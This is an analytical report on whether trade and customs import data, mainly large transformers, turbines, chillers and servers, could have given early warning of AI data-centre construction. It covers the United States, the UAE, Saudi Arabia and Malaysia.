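For a backtest, though, the main weakness is that Waugh drew up the list in 2026, when the boom was already well known. The study began when Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, kept asking why trade with Mexico hadn't fallen despite the tariffs. Mexico turned out to supply about a quarter of AI-related imports. This is good economics, but Waugh drew up the list of goods after the anomaly appeared, and an alarm would need the list beforehand.

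The model sorted codes by what the products are, not by how fast imports had grown, which avoids the crudest kind of hindsight. Hindsight may still have influenced the sorting, because a language model recent enough to use in 2026 was probably trained on many reports of transformer and copper shortages. Refined copper cathodes are on the list, and their imports rose by 150%. American traders rushed copper into the country in early 2025 because they expected a tariff, which may explain more of that rise than data centres do.

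Waugh got similar results with reworded prompts and with a coarser matching method that used no language model. The reworded prompts show that the finding doesn't depend on phrasing, but they do little to rule out hindsight, because the language model had the same recent knowledge each time. The coarser method is better evidence against hindsight, since broad industry categories leave less room to choose products whose imports were already known to have grown.

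An analyst could test the result further by drawing up the list from the parts schedule of a data centre built before 2020, or with a model trained only on older text, and checking whether the break still appears in 2024. The analyst could also draw up lists of goods relevant to other activities, such as hospital building or electric cars. The share of these lists whose imports diverge from other imports at some point would be the false-alarm rate. Waugh's low-relevance group can't provide this rate because it shows only that imports in general were flat.

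The size of the boom also depends on which products are counted as AI-related. The World Trade Organization counts about 100 product lines, which make up around 15% of world trade. De Soyres and colleagues at the Federal Reserve count three product codes, which make up about 2%.

### Servers and power equipment

Those three codes are 8471.50, for processing units such as complete AI servers; 8471.80, for other computer units, including the boards that hold AI chips; and 8473.30, for parts, including graphics cards. De Soyres and colleagues left out the codes for laptops and integrated circuits because both mix AI goods with many others. They add the three codes together partly because countries disagree about which one to use. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of this trade with the other. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan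 reported more under each of the other two.

The import code for a complete rack can also cover some power and cooling equipment. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) classifies Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 under 8471.50, including its cooling system, power module and networking equipment. Parts of a cooling plant can also fall under codes for other kinds of equipment. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a containerized control module from China* (2025) puts the control unit of a cooling station under 8537, together with switchgear.

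World imports under the three server codes grew steadily in 2024 and surged in the first quarter of 2025, partly because importers wanted to get ahead of tariffs. They then stayed high and roughly level until July 2025, when the data end. American imports kept climbing in 2026. In July, imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion from the month before and computer accessories by $6.6 billion. That one-month increase is more than 40 times the value of all the large transformers imported in January.

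Imports of power equipment began rising earlier and grew more slowly. The only continuous figures are for heading 8504, which is much broader. Imports under it rose from $16.1 billion in 2020, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, to $23.5 billion in 2022, according to OEC. That is about 21% a year, though 2020 was a pandemic year. TrendEconomy reports a further 16.7% rise in 2023, to $27 billion. Total American imports fell by 5% that year, based on figures in *Behind the Trade* (Downing, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), so heading 8504 diverged from other goods a year before Waugh's basket did. By February 2024, when the AI boom was starting to appear in the import statistics, the heading's growth over the year had slowed to 7%, according to US Trade Numbers' *Imports*. Imports under the heading totalled $35.4 billion in 2025, which amounts to growth of about 15% a year since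 2023.

Delivery times suggest that the power equipment imported in 2022 and 2023 was mostly not for the data centres that received servers from 2024, although power equipment normally arrives before servers on a building site. At the average wait reported in Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), about two and a half years, a transformer ordered in early 2023, when AI companies began to expand their plans, would have reached port in the second half of 2025. That fits the Korean figures, in which exports to the United States grew by 56% in 2024 and then almost doubled on a monthly basis in 2025. Most of the transformers ordered for the AI boom probably appear in import figures only from 2025 onwards, by which time Colossus 1 was running and Abilene was public. The earlier rise would have given useful warning, but AI explains less of it than of the later growth.

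### Abilene and Memphis

A single campus is hard to detect in national imports of $322.7 million a month. The 824 MW at Abilene needed about $26–52 million of imported large transformers if the developer bought them new. The United States imported that much every two and a half to five days in January 2026.

The real figure was probably lower, because the first two buildings could use the existing substation. The Coalition for a Prosperous America also reports that Crusoe, the company building the campus, has resorted to refurbishing transformers from closed power plants. It doesn't say how many or cite a document, so this is weak evidence of how much Abilene depends on them. But any transformer from an American power plant would have entered the import statistics decades ago, if at all.

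The temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis probably came from rental fleets, whose owners may have bought them years earlier, and American factories make many such units. If the turbines were bought earlier or made in the United States, one of the most conspicuous power plants at any AI site would not appear in import data for the year it was installed.

A developer that bought new turbines from a foreign manufacturer would be far easier to notice. A 200 MW campus that generated its own power with imported turbines would add 18% to 35% to the $364 million of US imports under 8411.82 in 2023, and a 1 GW campus could more than double that total. Turbines are therefore the only equipment for which a single American site might stand out, if the developer buys abroad, the machines arrive within a year and the importer declares them without their generators. The order could also appear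 in the exporting country's figures for sales to the United States.

Domestic production is likely to hide more sites from import data in future. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) reports that a Mississippi factory will make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA for voltages up to 230 kV. Thirteen of the largest would be enough for a 1 GW campus. Korean manufacturers are also expanding in Alabama and Tennessee, and one has completed a plant in Texas. Import totals could therefore fall even as construction grows.

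Suppliers can separate data centres from their other customers, which no tariff code does. The American manufacturer Hubbell reported that data centres' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*).

Filtering customs data by country of origin is a partial substitute, since data centres have been more willing than utilities to buy Chinese transformers. The published figures need care, though. The Coalition for a Prosperous America cites a Wood Mackenzie figure of more than 8,000 "high-power" Chinese transformers imported in the first ten months of 2025. It says utilities imported them, which is hard to reconcile with their reported reluctance to buy Chinese equipment. American imports from China under all of heading 8504 came to $3.6 billion that year, so the average unit cost at most $450,000.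 At $20 to $40 per kVA, that buys 11 to 22 MVA, less than a tenth of the capacity of a 250 MVA campus transformer.

Chinese goods can also reach the United States through other countries. Between 2020 and 2025, China's exports under this heading to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion, and Vietnam's to the United States rose by $1.4 billion. The Coalition interprets this as traders rerouting Chinese equipment, but Vietnamese factories buying Chinese parts would produce a similar pattern. The filter may also soon stop being useful because of the executive order of 26 August 2026. A drop in Chinese imports after that date would not be evidence that fewer data centres were under construction.

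### Shipment records

A bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for a cargo, normally gives the names of the sender and receiver, which national totals lack. It also gives the port, the weight and a description of the goods. The United States makes much of this information public for cargo that arrives by sea, and companies such as Panjiva, part of S&P Global, sell searchable versions.

These records have shown the boom as it happened. Panjiva's *Supply Chain Edge* summarises research that found surging shipments of cooling systems, transformers and servers for AI data centres. Its mention of Canada's new tariffs on Chinese electric cars dates it to about late summer 2024, several months before the Abilene announcement. It describes the industry without identifying a site. Panjiva's *GE and Siemens Mexican Operations Saved By Retained American Tariffs* is more specific, attributing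 $168 million of transformer exports in 12 months to one supplier, GE's Mexican subsidiary.

Naming the buyer is harder because the receiver on the document may be the manufacturer's American branch, a freight company, a building contractor or a project company with an uninformative name. Importers can also ask customs to withhold their names from the public record. Mexico supplies 34% of American transformer imports by value, according to the Climate Leadership Council, and much of that crosses the border by truck or train, which the public ship records don't cover. Panjiva's figure for GE shows that Mexican export data can fill part of this gap.

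Large transformers are probably the best case for this method, because they are few and very heavy. A 250 MVA unit weighs well over 100 tonnes, and moving it from the port usually takes a special rail car or a road permit for an oversized load. An analyst could list every sea shipment of a single transformer above 100 tonnes from 2022 to 2025, follow each one inland through those permits, and count how many went to Abilene, New Carlisle or Memphis and how many to ordinary substations. At $5–10 million each, $1.91 billion of imports would be 190 to 380 such units a year. The actual number would be lower because many of the imports are smaller transformers, so a small team could check them all.

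This would be a much better test for the United States than any threshold on national imports. It would still miss refurbished units, transformers from American factories and sites that connect to an existing substation. Abilene falls into at least one of these categories, so even perfect shipping records might have shown its chillers and servers before any large transformer.

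## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: large builds among large power projects

Both Gulf countries import far fewer large transformers than the United States, so a campus of a given size should be easier to see in their figures. Up to 2023, neither country's imports reached the alarm threshold, which was the right result because neither had yet broken ground on a large AI campus. Most of the import figures are missing for 2024 to 2026, when work on the campuses began. Announcements by companies and utilities fill part of the gap, and they also show that power stations, solar farms and grid works needed much more of the same equipment than the campuses did.

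### Imports up to 2023

| Large transformers, $ million | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 average | 145 | 319 |
| 2022 | 51–90 (calculated) | 152 |
| 2023 | 158 | 267 |
| Threshold | 226 | 922 |
| Threshold at 2025 prices | 400 | 1,632 |

TrendEconomy reports UAE imports of $158 million in 2023, and OEC reports a rise of $107 million that year. Both figures can be right if 2022 was unusually low. Subtracting one from the other gives $51 million for 2022, though the two databases may not share the same 2023 total. In OEC's own ranking, Germany was the fifth-largest importer, with $197 million, and the UAE was not in the top five. The UAE therefore imported less than $197 million in 2023 and less than $90 million in 2022, which is lower than in any year from 2015 to 2019.

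Saudi imports rose from about $152 million in 2022 to $267 million in 2023. OEC's list of the fastest-growing importers omits Saudi Arabia, which implies that its imports rose by no more than $107 million, from at least $160 million in 2022. With either 2022 figure, imports stayed below the baseline average.

Saudi Arabia was adding conventional data centres in these years. Al-Kinani (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*, reports that capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2023. The 2023 date looks early for such fast growth. If the date is right, capacity grew almost sevenfold while transformer imports were at half their usual level. Even if the growth took longer, large transformers for the extra 399 MW would have cost only $16–31 million in total, at the prices assumed earlier.

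### The Saudi peak of 2014 to 2016

Saudi imports of large transformers exceeded $500 million in both 2015 and 2016. The trade-data page *Saudi Arabia* also gives an average fall of 16.5% a year between 2014 and 2019, which implies imports of about $414 million in 2014. The peak therefore lasted at least three years.

A search in December 2026 found no source that explains why Saudi Arabia imported so many large transformers. Power stations and grid expansion are the most likely cause, since few other buyers need that many. FRED's *Nominal Imports of Goods and Services for Saudi Arabia* shows that the country's total imports also tripled, from 307 billion riyals in 2005 to 971 billion in 2014. Data centres can't be the cause, because the 68 MW that existed in 2021 would have needed only about $3–5 million of large transformers.

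If an analyst had used 2017 to 2019 as the baseline and set an alarm at two standard deviations above the mean, a common rule of thumb, the threshold would have been $382 million. Imports in 2014, 2015 and 2016 all exceeded it. Together, those three years were about $905 million above the baseline, enough for at least 11 campuses of 1 GW each, although the country had almost no data centres.

The prediction limit used for the other thresholds would instead trigger no alarm in any of the peak years. With only three baseline years, the limit is $675 million, about five standard deviations above the mean. But it would also miss a real build unless at least six 1 GW campuses imported their transformers in the same year. Including the peak in the baseline, as the table does, makes the rule even less sensitive.

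### What exists for 2024 to 2026

The UAE's product-level figures are slow to appear. Trade Bottlenecks' *Extreme Import Bottlenecks* lists goods that a country buys mostly from one supplier, using the latest year available, which is 2023 for the UAE. Trade Bottlenecks already uses 2025 figures for Saudi Arabia, so an analyst should be able to download recent Saudi figures for large transformers, even though they don't appear on any published page.

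The delay alone would make the test fail for Stargate UAE, which its developers announced in May 2025. If the UAE's 2025 figures were still unavailable in December 2026, any alarm based on them would come more than 18 months after the announcement.

Exporters' records are the obvious substitute. Ten countries supplied 82% of Emirati imports under heading 8504 in 2023, and China alone supplied 38%. Adding up those ten countries' monthly exports of large transformers to the UAE would give a usable series, though no published total turned up. The series would need correcting for re-exports, because exporters may name the UAE as the destination of goods that Emirati traders then sell on to other countries.

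A few partial figures suggest that Saudi Arabia's imports under heading 8504 rose. Imports from Turkey came to $104 million in 2024, according to Trading Economics' *Saudi Arabia Imports from Turkey of Electrical, electronic equipment*. Trading Economics' *Saudi Arabia Imports from Sweden of Electrical, electronic equipment* gives $84 million for Sweden. Neither country was among the top five suppliers in 2022, when OEC put the fifth at $40 million, so imports from each at least doubled in two years. The heading also covers converters for long-distance direct-current lines, so the increase may have little to do with transformers.

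Saudi imports also rose in the broader category of machinery and electrical equipment, which includes AI servers as well as goods ranging from phones to power-station turbines. The General Authority for Statistics' *International Trade in goods, October 2025* reports that imports in this category were 26.3% higher than a year earlier, while total imports grew by only 4.3%. Imports in the category had already risen by 28.5% in 2024, before Humain broke ground anywhere.

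### Power for the Abu Dhabi campus

The best early sign of the Abu Dhabi campus came from the trade press. In September 2024, *Abu Dhabi plans 5GW gas-fired projects* (Aguinaldo, 2024) reported that Taqa, Abu Dhabi's state-controlled power company, planned about 5,000 MW of gas-fired plants, mainly to support the country's AI strategy. Taqa was already talking to equipment suppliers. Eight months later, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW AI campus, with Stargate UAE as its first 1 GW. Readers of the article could already have guessed that someone was planning several gigawatts of data centres.

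The first of the gas plants then moved quickly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Contractors submit proposals for a 1 GW plant at Al Dhafra |
| March 2025 | Trade press names Ansaldo Energia of Italy as the turbine supplier |
| April 2025 | Taqa signs a 24-year contract to sell the power |
| May 2025 | Trade press reports the order for four turbines; governments announce the campus |
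| December 2025 | Taqa completes the financing, with construction under way |
| May 2027 | Plant due to start |

Cook (2025) reports in *Ansaldo Energia Supplies AE94.3A Turbines, Generators for Al Dhafra Plant* that Taqa ordered the generators along with the turbines. Aigazine's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity*, a second-hand account of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, places four Ansaldo turbines of 340 MW each on the Stargate site, where they would deliver about 1 GW in desert heat. The model and number match Taqa's order, so these are probably the same machines. Their exact location is less certain, because Cook describes a plant connected to a nearby solar park. The link to data centres is firmer, because Taqa and the state utility Ewec state in Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing* that the plant will supply data centre projects.

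At the turbine prices estimated earlier, 1,360 MW would cost $299–585 million. The UAE imported at most $279 million under the code for large gas turbines in 2023, so the order should be easy to see if the machines arrive within a year and importers declare them under that code, though setting a proper threshold would require more years of data. But with the plant due in May 2027, most of the turbines will probably arrive in 2026, long after the campus became public. Italian export statistics would not record the sale until the turbines shipped.

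A turbine alarm would also be hard to interpret. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* quotes an industry source who describes the Al Dhafra turbines as backup for a huge solar project. The National's *Taqa and Ewec to develop 1GW gas turbine plant in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reports that Ewec had earlier asked for 5.1 GW of new gas capacity to balance solar power and meet peak demand. These explanations overlap with the AI explanation, because Abu Dhabi intends the solar project to support AI too. Even someone who knew the buyer, the supplier and the site could not have determined what share of the turbines was for data centres.

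No published source names the makers of the transformers or chillers for Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI lists the cooling type as unknown. G42 reported in October 2025 that equipment with long delivery times was on site. At the average wait of 128 weeks, a transformer that arrived that month would have been ordered in about spring 2023, two years before the project was announced. The developer more likely used stock, an order meant for another project or a faster supplier. There is no evidence that any of the equipment reached the UAE before May 2025.

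The first 200 MW is due in December 2026, five months before the gas plant, so it will have to start on other power, presumably from the grid. Its two or so large transformers would cost $8–16 million, far below the smallest visible jump of $145 million at 2025 prices. The transformer rule would therefore almost certainly miss the first phase, and would probably miss the full gigawatt even if all its transformers arrived in one year.

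### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Humain's construction is at an earlier stage than its announcements suggest. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that builders had begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast. A month later, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that the company was still seeking a contractor for another 100 MW site, estimated to cost $1 billion. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an 84 MW addition, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. Most of the heavy equipment for these sites has probably not reached Saudi Arabia yet.

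In Saudi Arabia, the grid connections are further ahead than the chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans that Humain signed with the country's National Infrastructure Fund in November 2026. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips for about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections sized for 1 GW. Large transformers for that gigawatt would use 10% to 21% of the second loan. They could arrive years before most of the data centres, so a good detector might correctly find the substations while most of the campus was still unbuilt.

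The loan also suggests that Humain will rely on the grid. No public source reports gas turbines at its sites. Al-Kinani reports that Saudi Arabia may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generation by 2030 for its data centres, but the turbines would go to power companies.

Saudi Arabia's baseline imports of large transformers vary too much for data centre purchases to be detectable. The government aims for 6.9 GW of data centres by 2034. If the country imported the large transformers for all 6.9 GW in a single year, they would cost $270–545 million, a quarter to a half of the increase needed for detection at 2025 prices.

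### Other buyers of the same equipment

Data centres used about 3 TWh of electricity in the UAE in 2025, or 2% of the national total, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current demand. That figure is about right, since 5 GW running all year would use 44 TWh and the country used 173 TWh. Until the full campus is running, most new transformers will serve other users.

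The table compares the campus with Abu Dhabi's power projects. The calculation assumes that all the power from each plant passes through one set of large transformers, with a power factor of 0.95 and no spares.

| Project | Size | Large transformers needed (calculated) | Cost at $20–40 per kVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 395 MVA | $8–16 million |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | 1,970 MVA | $39–79 million |
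| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1,360 MW | 1,430 MVA | $29–57 million |
| Madinat Zayed gas plant | 1,500 MW | 1,580 MVA | $32–63 million |
| Taweelah C gas plant | 2,600 MW | 2,740 MVA | $55–109 million |
| Al Nouf gas plant | 3,300 MW | 3,470 MVA | $69–139 million |
| Round-the-clock solar project | 5,200 MW | Up to 5,470 MVA | Up to $109–219 million |

The five power projects together need up to seven times as much transformer capacity as the complete Stargate UAE. The solar project alone could cause a visible jump in imports if its transformers arrived in one year. MEED's *Taqa and Ewec sign Dhafra OCGT and grid contracts* (2025) reports another $2.45 billion or so of grid works to connect the new plants to new sources of demand. If a tenth of that were spent on imported large transformers, it would exceed the cost of the large transformers for three 1 GW campuses. The UAE's import figures for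 2025 or 2026 are therefore quite likely to trigger an alarm once they appear. Mechanical scoring would count that alarm as a hit for Stargate UAE or for the smaller campus in Ajman, although the two campuses would explain only a small part of the rise.

Turbines have the same problem. According to Aguinaldo's article, Madinat Zayed is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, a few months after Al Dhafra, so the turbines for both may arrive in the same year. Ewec plans to use Madinat Zayed as ordinary backup for the grid. Mishra (2026), in *Siemens Energy chosen for 2.6GW Taweelah C turbine supply*, reports an order for three gas turbines and two steam turbines for Taweelah C. Before these projects, Ewec had not awarded a combined-cycle plant since 2020. A baseline from the years in between would set the threshold too low for the orders that followed.

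Oil, gas and water projects add to the demand. In August 2026, Adnoc Gas, the state gas processor, awarded a $3.9 billion contract for a new processing unit with large compressors and its own 220 kV switching station. Abu Dhabi is moving its desalination to reverse osmosis, which uses electric pumps to push seawater through membranes. According to Energy Connects' *TAQA and EWEC drive UAE’s AI strategy and net zero goals*, this method will supply more than 92% of the emirate's water. District cooling plants, which chill water centrally and pipe it to many buildings, are the main difficulty for the chiller codes because they use the same large machines as data centres, and Gulf developers build them for ordinary housing and offices.

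Saudi Arabia's other buyers are larger still. The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia Country Commercial Guide* cites a forecast that generating capacity will grow from 88 GW in 2024 to 116 GW in 2029. Connecting 5.7 GW of new plant a year would take about 6,000 MVA of large transformers, as much as three 1 GW campuses need, not counting the substations that receive the power. MEED reported in November 2026 that one Saudi contractor, Alfanar Projects, had won as many as eight substation awards earlier in the year. Foreign companies had submitted the lowest bids for two more substations in Riyadh Province, each worth about $50 million, which will connect a solar farm and an entertainment district.

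### Local factories and trade through Dubai

Local manufacture weakens the import signal from the smaller transformers beside each hall, even though one campus could double the UAE's imports of them. In 2019, the UAE exported $38.9 million of liquid-filled transformers between 650 and 10,000 kVA, of which only $16.1 million was re-exported foreign equipment, according to *United Arab Emirates*. Emirati factories presumably made the rest. The equivalent figures for Saudi Arabia were $14.8 million and $1 million. A developer in either country could buy many of these units from a local factory, and customs would record only the imported parts and materials.

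The UAE exported $6.4 million of large transformers in 2019, of which $4.7 million were re-exports, so it produced very little for export. By 2023, exports had grown to $53 million. New factories or more re-exporting could explain the growth, and the 2023 figures do not separate the two.

Traders in the UAE also supply neighbouring countries. The UAE exported $146 million of goods under heading 8504 to Saudi Arabia in 2023, more than to any other country. Most of that was probably converters and parts, because total Emirati exports of large transformers were only $53 million. Still, a transformer bound for Riyadh that lands in Dubai first can raise Emirati imports and cause a false alarm for the UAE. Subtracting exports corrects for this, and would lower the UAE's 2023 import figure from $158 million to $105 million. The baseline needs the same correction, or the rule would compare net imports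 with gross imports.

### Prefabricated substations

A substation can also arrive as a set of factory-built modules. Chu (2026), in *China-made prefabricated substations win favor with global clients*, describes a 400 kV substation that the Chinese company TGOOD supplied to a Middle Eastern customer. It had 24 modules and took less than six months from order to power-on, compared with 18 months to two years for a conventional substation. These figures come from the manufacturer and were reported in a Chinese state newspaper. TGOOD has also qualified as a supplier of 380 kV substations to Saudi Arabia's main electricity company.

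An importer might declare such modules as switchgear, transformers or even prefabricated buildings, depending on what is inside and how the parts are shipped. The largest oil-filled transformers are so heavy that they would probably still travel separately, under their usual code. Smaller ones inside a module could go unrecorded under the transformer codes. Short delivery times also shorten the warning. If the whole job takes six months, the equipment may clear customs only two or three months before the site has power, and monthly statistics take more than one of those months to appear.

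### The UAE's import approvals

The Emirati government has much better import data than it publishes. The IEA's *List of goods subject to import and export restrictions* shows that importers need official approval in advance for transformers above 500 kVA, cooling machines and thermal alternators (the generators in fuel-burning power stations). That limit is low enough to cover the transformers beside each data hall as well as those in the main substation. The list does not name gas turbines.

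Unlike national totals, an approval record presumably identifies the importer, and it must exist before the goods arrive. With the approvals for 2024 and 2025, an analyst could separate the purchases of Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE, from those of Taqa. But the records are not public, and the government that keeps them also backs the campus.

### The war of 2026

In February 2026, the United States and Israel struck Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf neighbours that host American forces. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target.

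Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest of the 5 GW would probably spread across several sites, some of them underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. In November, Epoch AI still expected the first 200 MW in December 2026, based mostly on a satellite image taken before the war.

No published figures show how the war affected deliveries of transformers, chillers or turbines. It probably disrupted them, because ships bound for Abu Dhabi or Dammam pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Dammam's seaport handled a quarter of Saudi imports in October 2025. Delays would push equipment from one year's figures into the next. Cargo for the UAE might also land in Oman or on the Saudi Red Sea coast and continue by road, which could distort the records of countries that would otherwise serve as controls.

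Replacing damaged electrical equipment, by contrast, would raise imports even if no new data centre were built. Such replacements may be needed at sites such as Borouge's petrochemical complex at Ruwais, which the company has had to restore after Iranian attacks. The import figure for 2026 would therefore be weak evidence for or against AI construction, whether it was high or low. It is safest to score 2026 separately from the other years.

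Dispersing the campus would make it harder to find in satellite images, but it would hardly change the national import total. Ten 100 MW sites need about as much transformer and cooling capacity as one 1 GW site, and may need more because the redesign reportedly includes extra backup power and cooling.

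## Malaysia: a small, steady baseline and a rapid build in Johor

Of the four countries, Malaysia is where the rule is most likely to work. Its baseline imports of large transformers were small and fairly steady, so a modest jump should stand out. Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, has since become the focus of a data centre boom. However, a search in December 2026 found no published figure for Malaysian imports under 8504.23 after 2019, so the main test has no data. The available figures cover broader categories. Among them, the clearest jump is in computers and their parts, but Malaysian factories also import these to assemble servers for other countries.

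### What the Johor campuses would have added

DayOne's 473 MW Nusajaya campus needs about 930 MVA of large transformers, which would cost $19–37 million. The smallest visible jump in Malaysia is $47 million at 2025 prices, so the rule would probably miss Nusajaya even if all its transformers arrived in one year. An alarm would be more likely if several campuses totalling 0.6 to 1.2 GW of IT power imported their transformers in the same year. That is plausible in Johor, where developers have been working on several sites at once.

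Imports may also be less steady than the 2016 to 2019 figures suggest. The trade-data page *Malaysia* gives average growth of 8.5% a year between 2014 and 2019, which implies imports of about $33 million in 2014. They then doubled to $70 million in 2015 before settling near $50 million. Adding 2014 to the baseline raises the smallest visible jump to $57 million at 2025 prices and makes 2015 harder to dismiss as an outlier.

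Another page for *Malaysia* has a second series that could help. It covers dry transformers above 500 kVA, which can stand beside each data hall. Malaysia imported $57.7 million of these in 2019, the fourth most of any country. The table applies the earlier method to both series, assuming that Nusajaya imported everything in one year, that all its smaller transformers were dry and that the prices of both types rose by 77%.

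| Calculated, $ million | Baseline mean | Smallest visible jump at 2025 prices | Nusajaya's purchases | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 54 | 47 | 19–37 | 8–29% |
| Dry transformers above 500 kVA | 58 | 44 | 19–34 | 9–27% |
| Both added together | 113 | 49 | 37–71 | 28–86% |

Adding the two series together works better because a campus buys both types of transformer, while the total varied hardly more than either series alone. Imports of the two types peaked in different years, large transformers in 2015 and dry ones in 2017. Five years of data are too few to show whether that timing was luck, but an analyst could still set a rule based on the total in advance.

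### The figures that would settle the matter

Malaysia was not among the five largest net importers of large transformers in 2023, according to OEC. The fifth-largest, Iraq, had net imports of $150 million. Malaysia exported only $23,067 of large transformers in 2019, according to *Malaysia*. If its exports were still negligible in 2023, it imported less than about $150 million that year. That almost rules out an alarm at the price-adjusted threshold of $143 million, but imports could still have exceeded the unadjusted threshold of $81 million.

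These are the figures an analyst would need:

| Series | Period | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers (8504.23) | Monthly, 2020–2026 | Alarm if a 12-month total passes $81 million, or $143 million after adjusting for prices |
| Dry transformers above 500 kVA (8504.34) | Monthly, 2020–2026 | Alarm if the total with large transformers passes $140 million, or $248 million after adjusting |
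| Large gas turbines and generating sets (8411.82, 8502.39) | Monthly, 2015–2026 | Whether anyone imported enough turbines to power a campus |
| Chillers (8418.61, 8418.69) | Monthly, 2015–2026 | Whether cooling imports rose with transformer imports |
| Large transformers sold to Malaysia, from exporters' records | Monthly, 2015–2026 | Whether the Malaysian figures are complete |

The thresholds for turbines and chillers need a baseline first, which is why those series have to start in 2015.

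Most of this data probably exists. CEIC's *Malaysia Imports* has monthly series for narrow product groups from January 2000. Malaysian customs also record more detail than the six-digit code provides. Treayo, a tariff database, lists a separate Malaysian line for transformers of 15 to 20 MVA, and Myanmar Trade Portal's *Exceeding 20,000 kVA but not exceeding 30,000 kVA* shows the next size up in the tariff that Southeast Asian countries share. Another line presumably covers everything above 30 MVA, which would include most transformers for a large campus. Malaysia measures the 15 to 20 MVA line by number of transformers, so an analyst could count them and avoid the problem of rising prices.

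Malaysian figures may narrow down the location. OEC breaks down the country's monthly transformer trade by state, and the official statistics include tables of imports by state and point of entry. A jump in Johor alone would be much better evidence than a national one. But if the figures list a shipment under the state where the importer has its head office, a purchase for Johor might appear under Kuala Lumpur. A breakdown by port could overstate Johor's imports, since equipment landed there can go anywhere on the peninsula.

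Exporters' records need a similar check, starting with Chinese customs data, because China supplied more than half of Malaysia's imports under heading 8504 in 2022. Singapore came second, at $149 million, but some of that equipment probably came from elsewhere and only passed through Singapore's port. The original exporter may have recorded Singapore rather than Malaysia as the destination.

Any alarm in the monthly figures could have come quickly. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2026) for December 2025 came out on 20 January, less than three weeks after the month ended. That is faster than the five weeks assumed earlier, though product-level figures may take longer.

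### What the broader categories recorded

Imports under heading 8504, which includes all transformers and converters, did not surge. They were $1.9 billion in 2022, according to OEC, and $1.79 billion in 2023, according to TrendEconomy. In October 2024, they were only 1.3% higher than a year earlier, although crews had been working at Nusajaya for 16 months.

Even so, this doesn't rule out a jump in large transformers. The 1.3% increase amounts to 10.2 million ringgit in one month. Over a year, that would be about $27 million, the smallest jump visible at baseline prices. A fall in imports of phone chargers or solar inverters could also have hidden a larger rise in large transformers.

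Switchgear imports would have given a false alarm. CEIC's *Malaysia Imports* has monthly figures up to March 2025 for circuit breakers rated below 72.5 kV, a range that includes the ones that distribute power within a campus. These imports reached a record 31.7 million ringgit in September 2022, about four times the usual monthly figure. A rule that flagged each new record would have counted this as a detection of Nusajaya, because the window for that site opened in June 2022. But crews did not break ground there until June 2023. Imports of babies' clothes also reached a record in September 2022, and Malaysia's total imports that quarter were 46.5% higher than a year before.

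Other switchgear series did not reach record highs during the build. Imports of isolating switches peaked at 80 million ringgit in September 2012 and were only 5 million in March 2025. Malaysia imported only $138 million of high-voltage switchgear in 2022, according to OEC, so a large order for one campus might be visible in the total. Nobody appears to have published annual totals for later years.

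Official 2024 figures are available for a few relevant categories, and the changes below come from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Monthly External Trade Statistics* (2024).

| Imports, billion ringgit | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling equipment | 8.1 | 9.4 | +16% |
| Electric motors and generators | 4.6 | 6.4 | +39% |
| Machinery for particular industries | 21.9 | 31.2 | +42% |
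| Parts for computers and office machines | 9.1 | 20.6 | +127% |
| All imports | 1,211 | 1,371 | +13% |

Imports of cooling equipment grew only slightly faster than imports in general. The increase was worth about $280 million, while the chillers for all of Nusajaya would cost $60–179 million at the prices assumed earlier. The increase could therefore have included chillers for the whole campus without looking unusual.

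The 39% rise in motors and generators is more interesting because the category includes backup diesel generators, but it also includes factory motors and power station generators. Figures for diesel generating sets alone would show how much of the rise could be due to data centres.

### How Johor's campuses get their power

Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company, runs the grid on the Malay Peninsula, so a Johor campus that doesn't generate its own power needs a supply agreement with Tenaga. One that draws several hundred megawatts will usually need a new substation too. The agreement comes before most of the construction, so its date and contracted load would reveal more about a campus, and earlier, than any import figure.

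Who bought the transformers matters for the backtest. If Tenaga bought them, they may have come from its stock or a standing order, and could have entered Malaysia before the developer chose a site. If the developer bought them, they probably arrived within a year or so of first power.

The timing of any alarm also depends on whether the developer built the whole substation at once. Nusajaya had 50 MW running by December 2024. If its substation was already big enough for the full 473 MW, all the large transformers had arrived by then. If the developer expanded the substation in stages, most of them arrived later. In that case, the campus could not have set off an alarm before it was running, because the first 50 MW needed only $2–4 million of large transformers.

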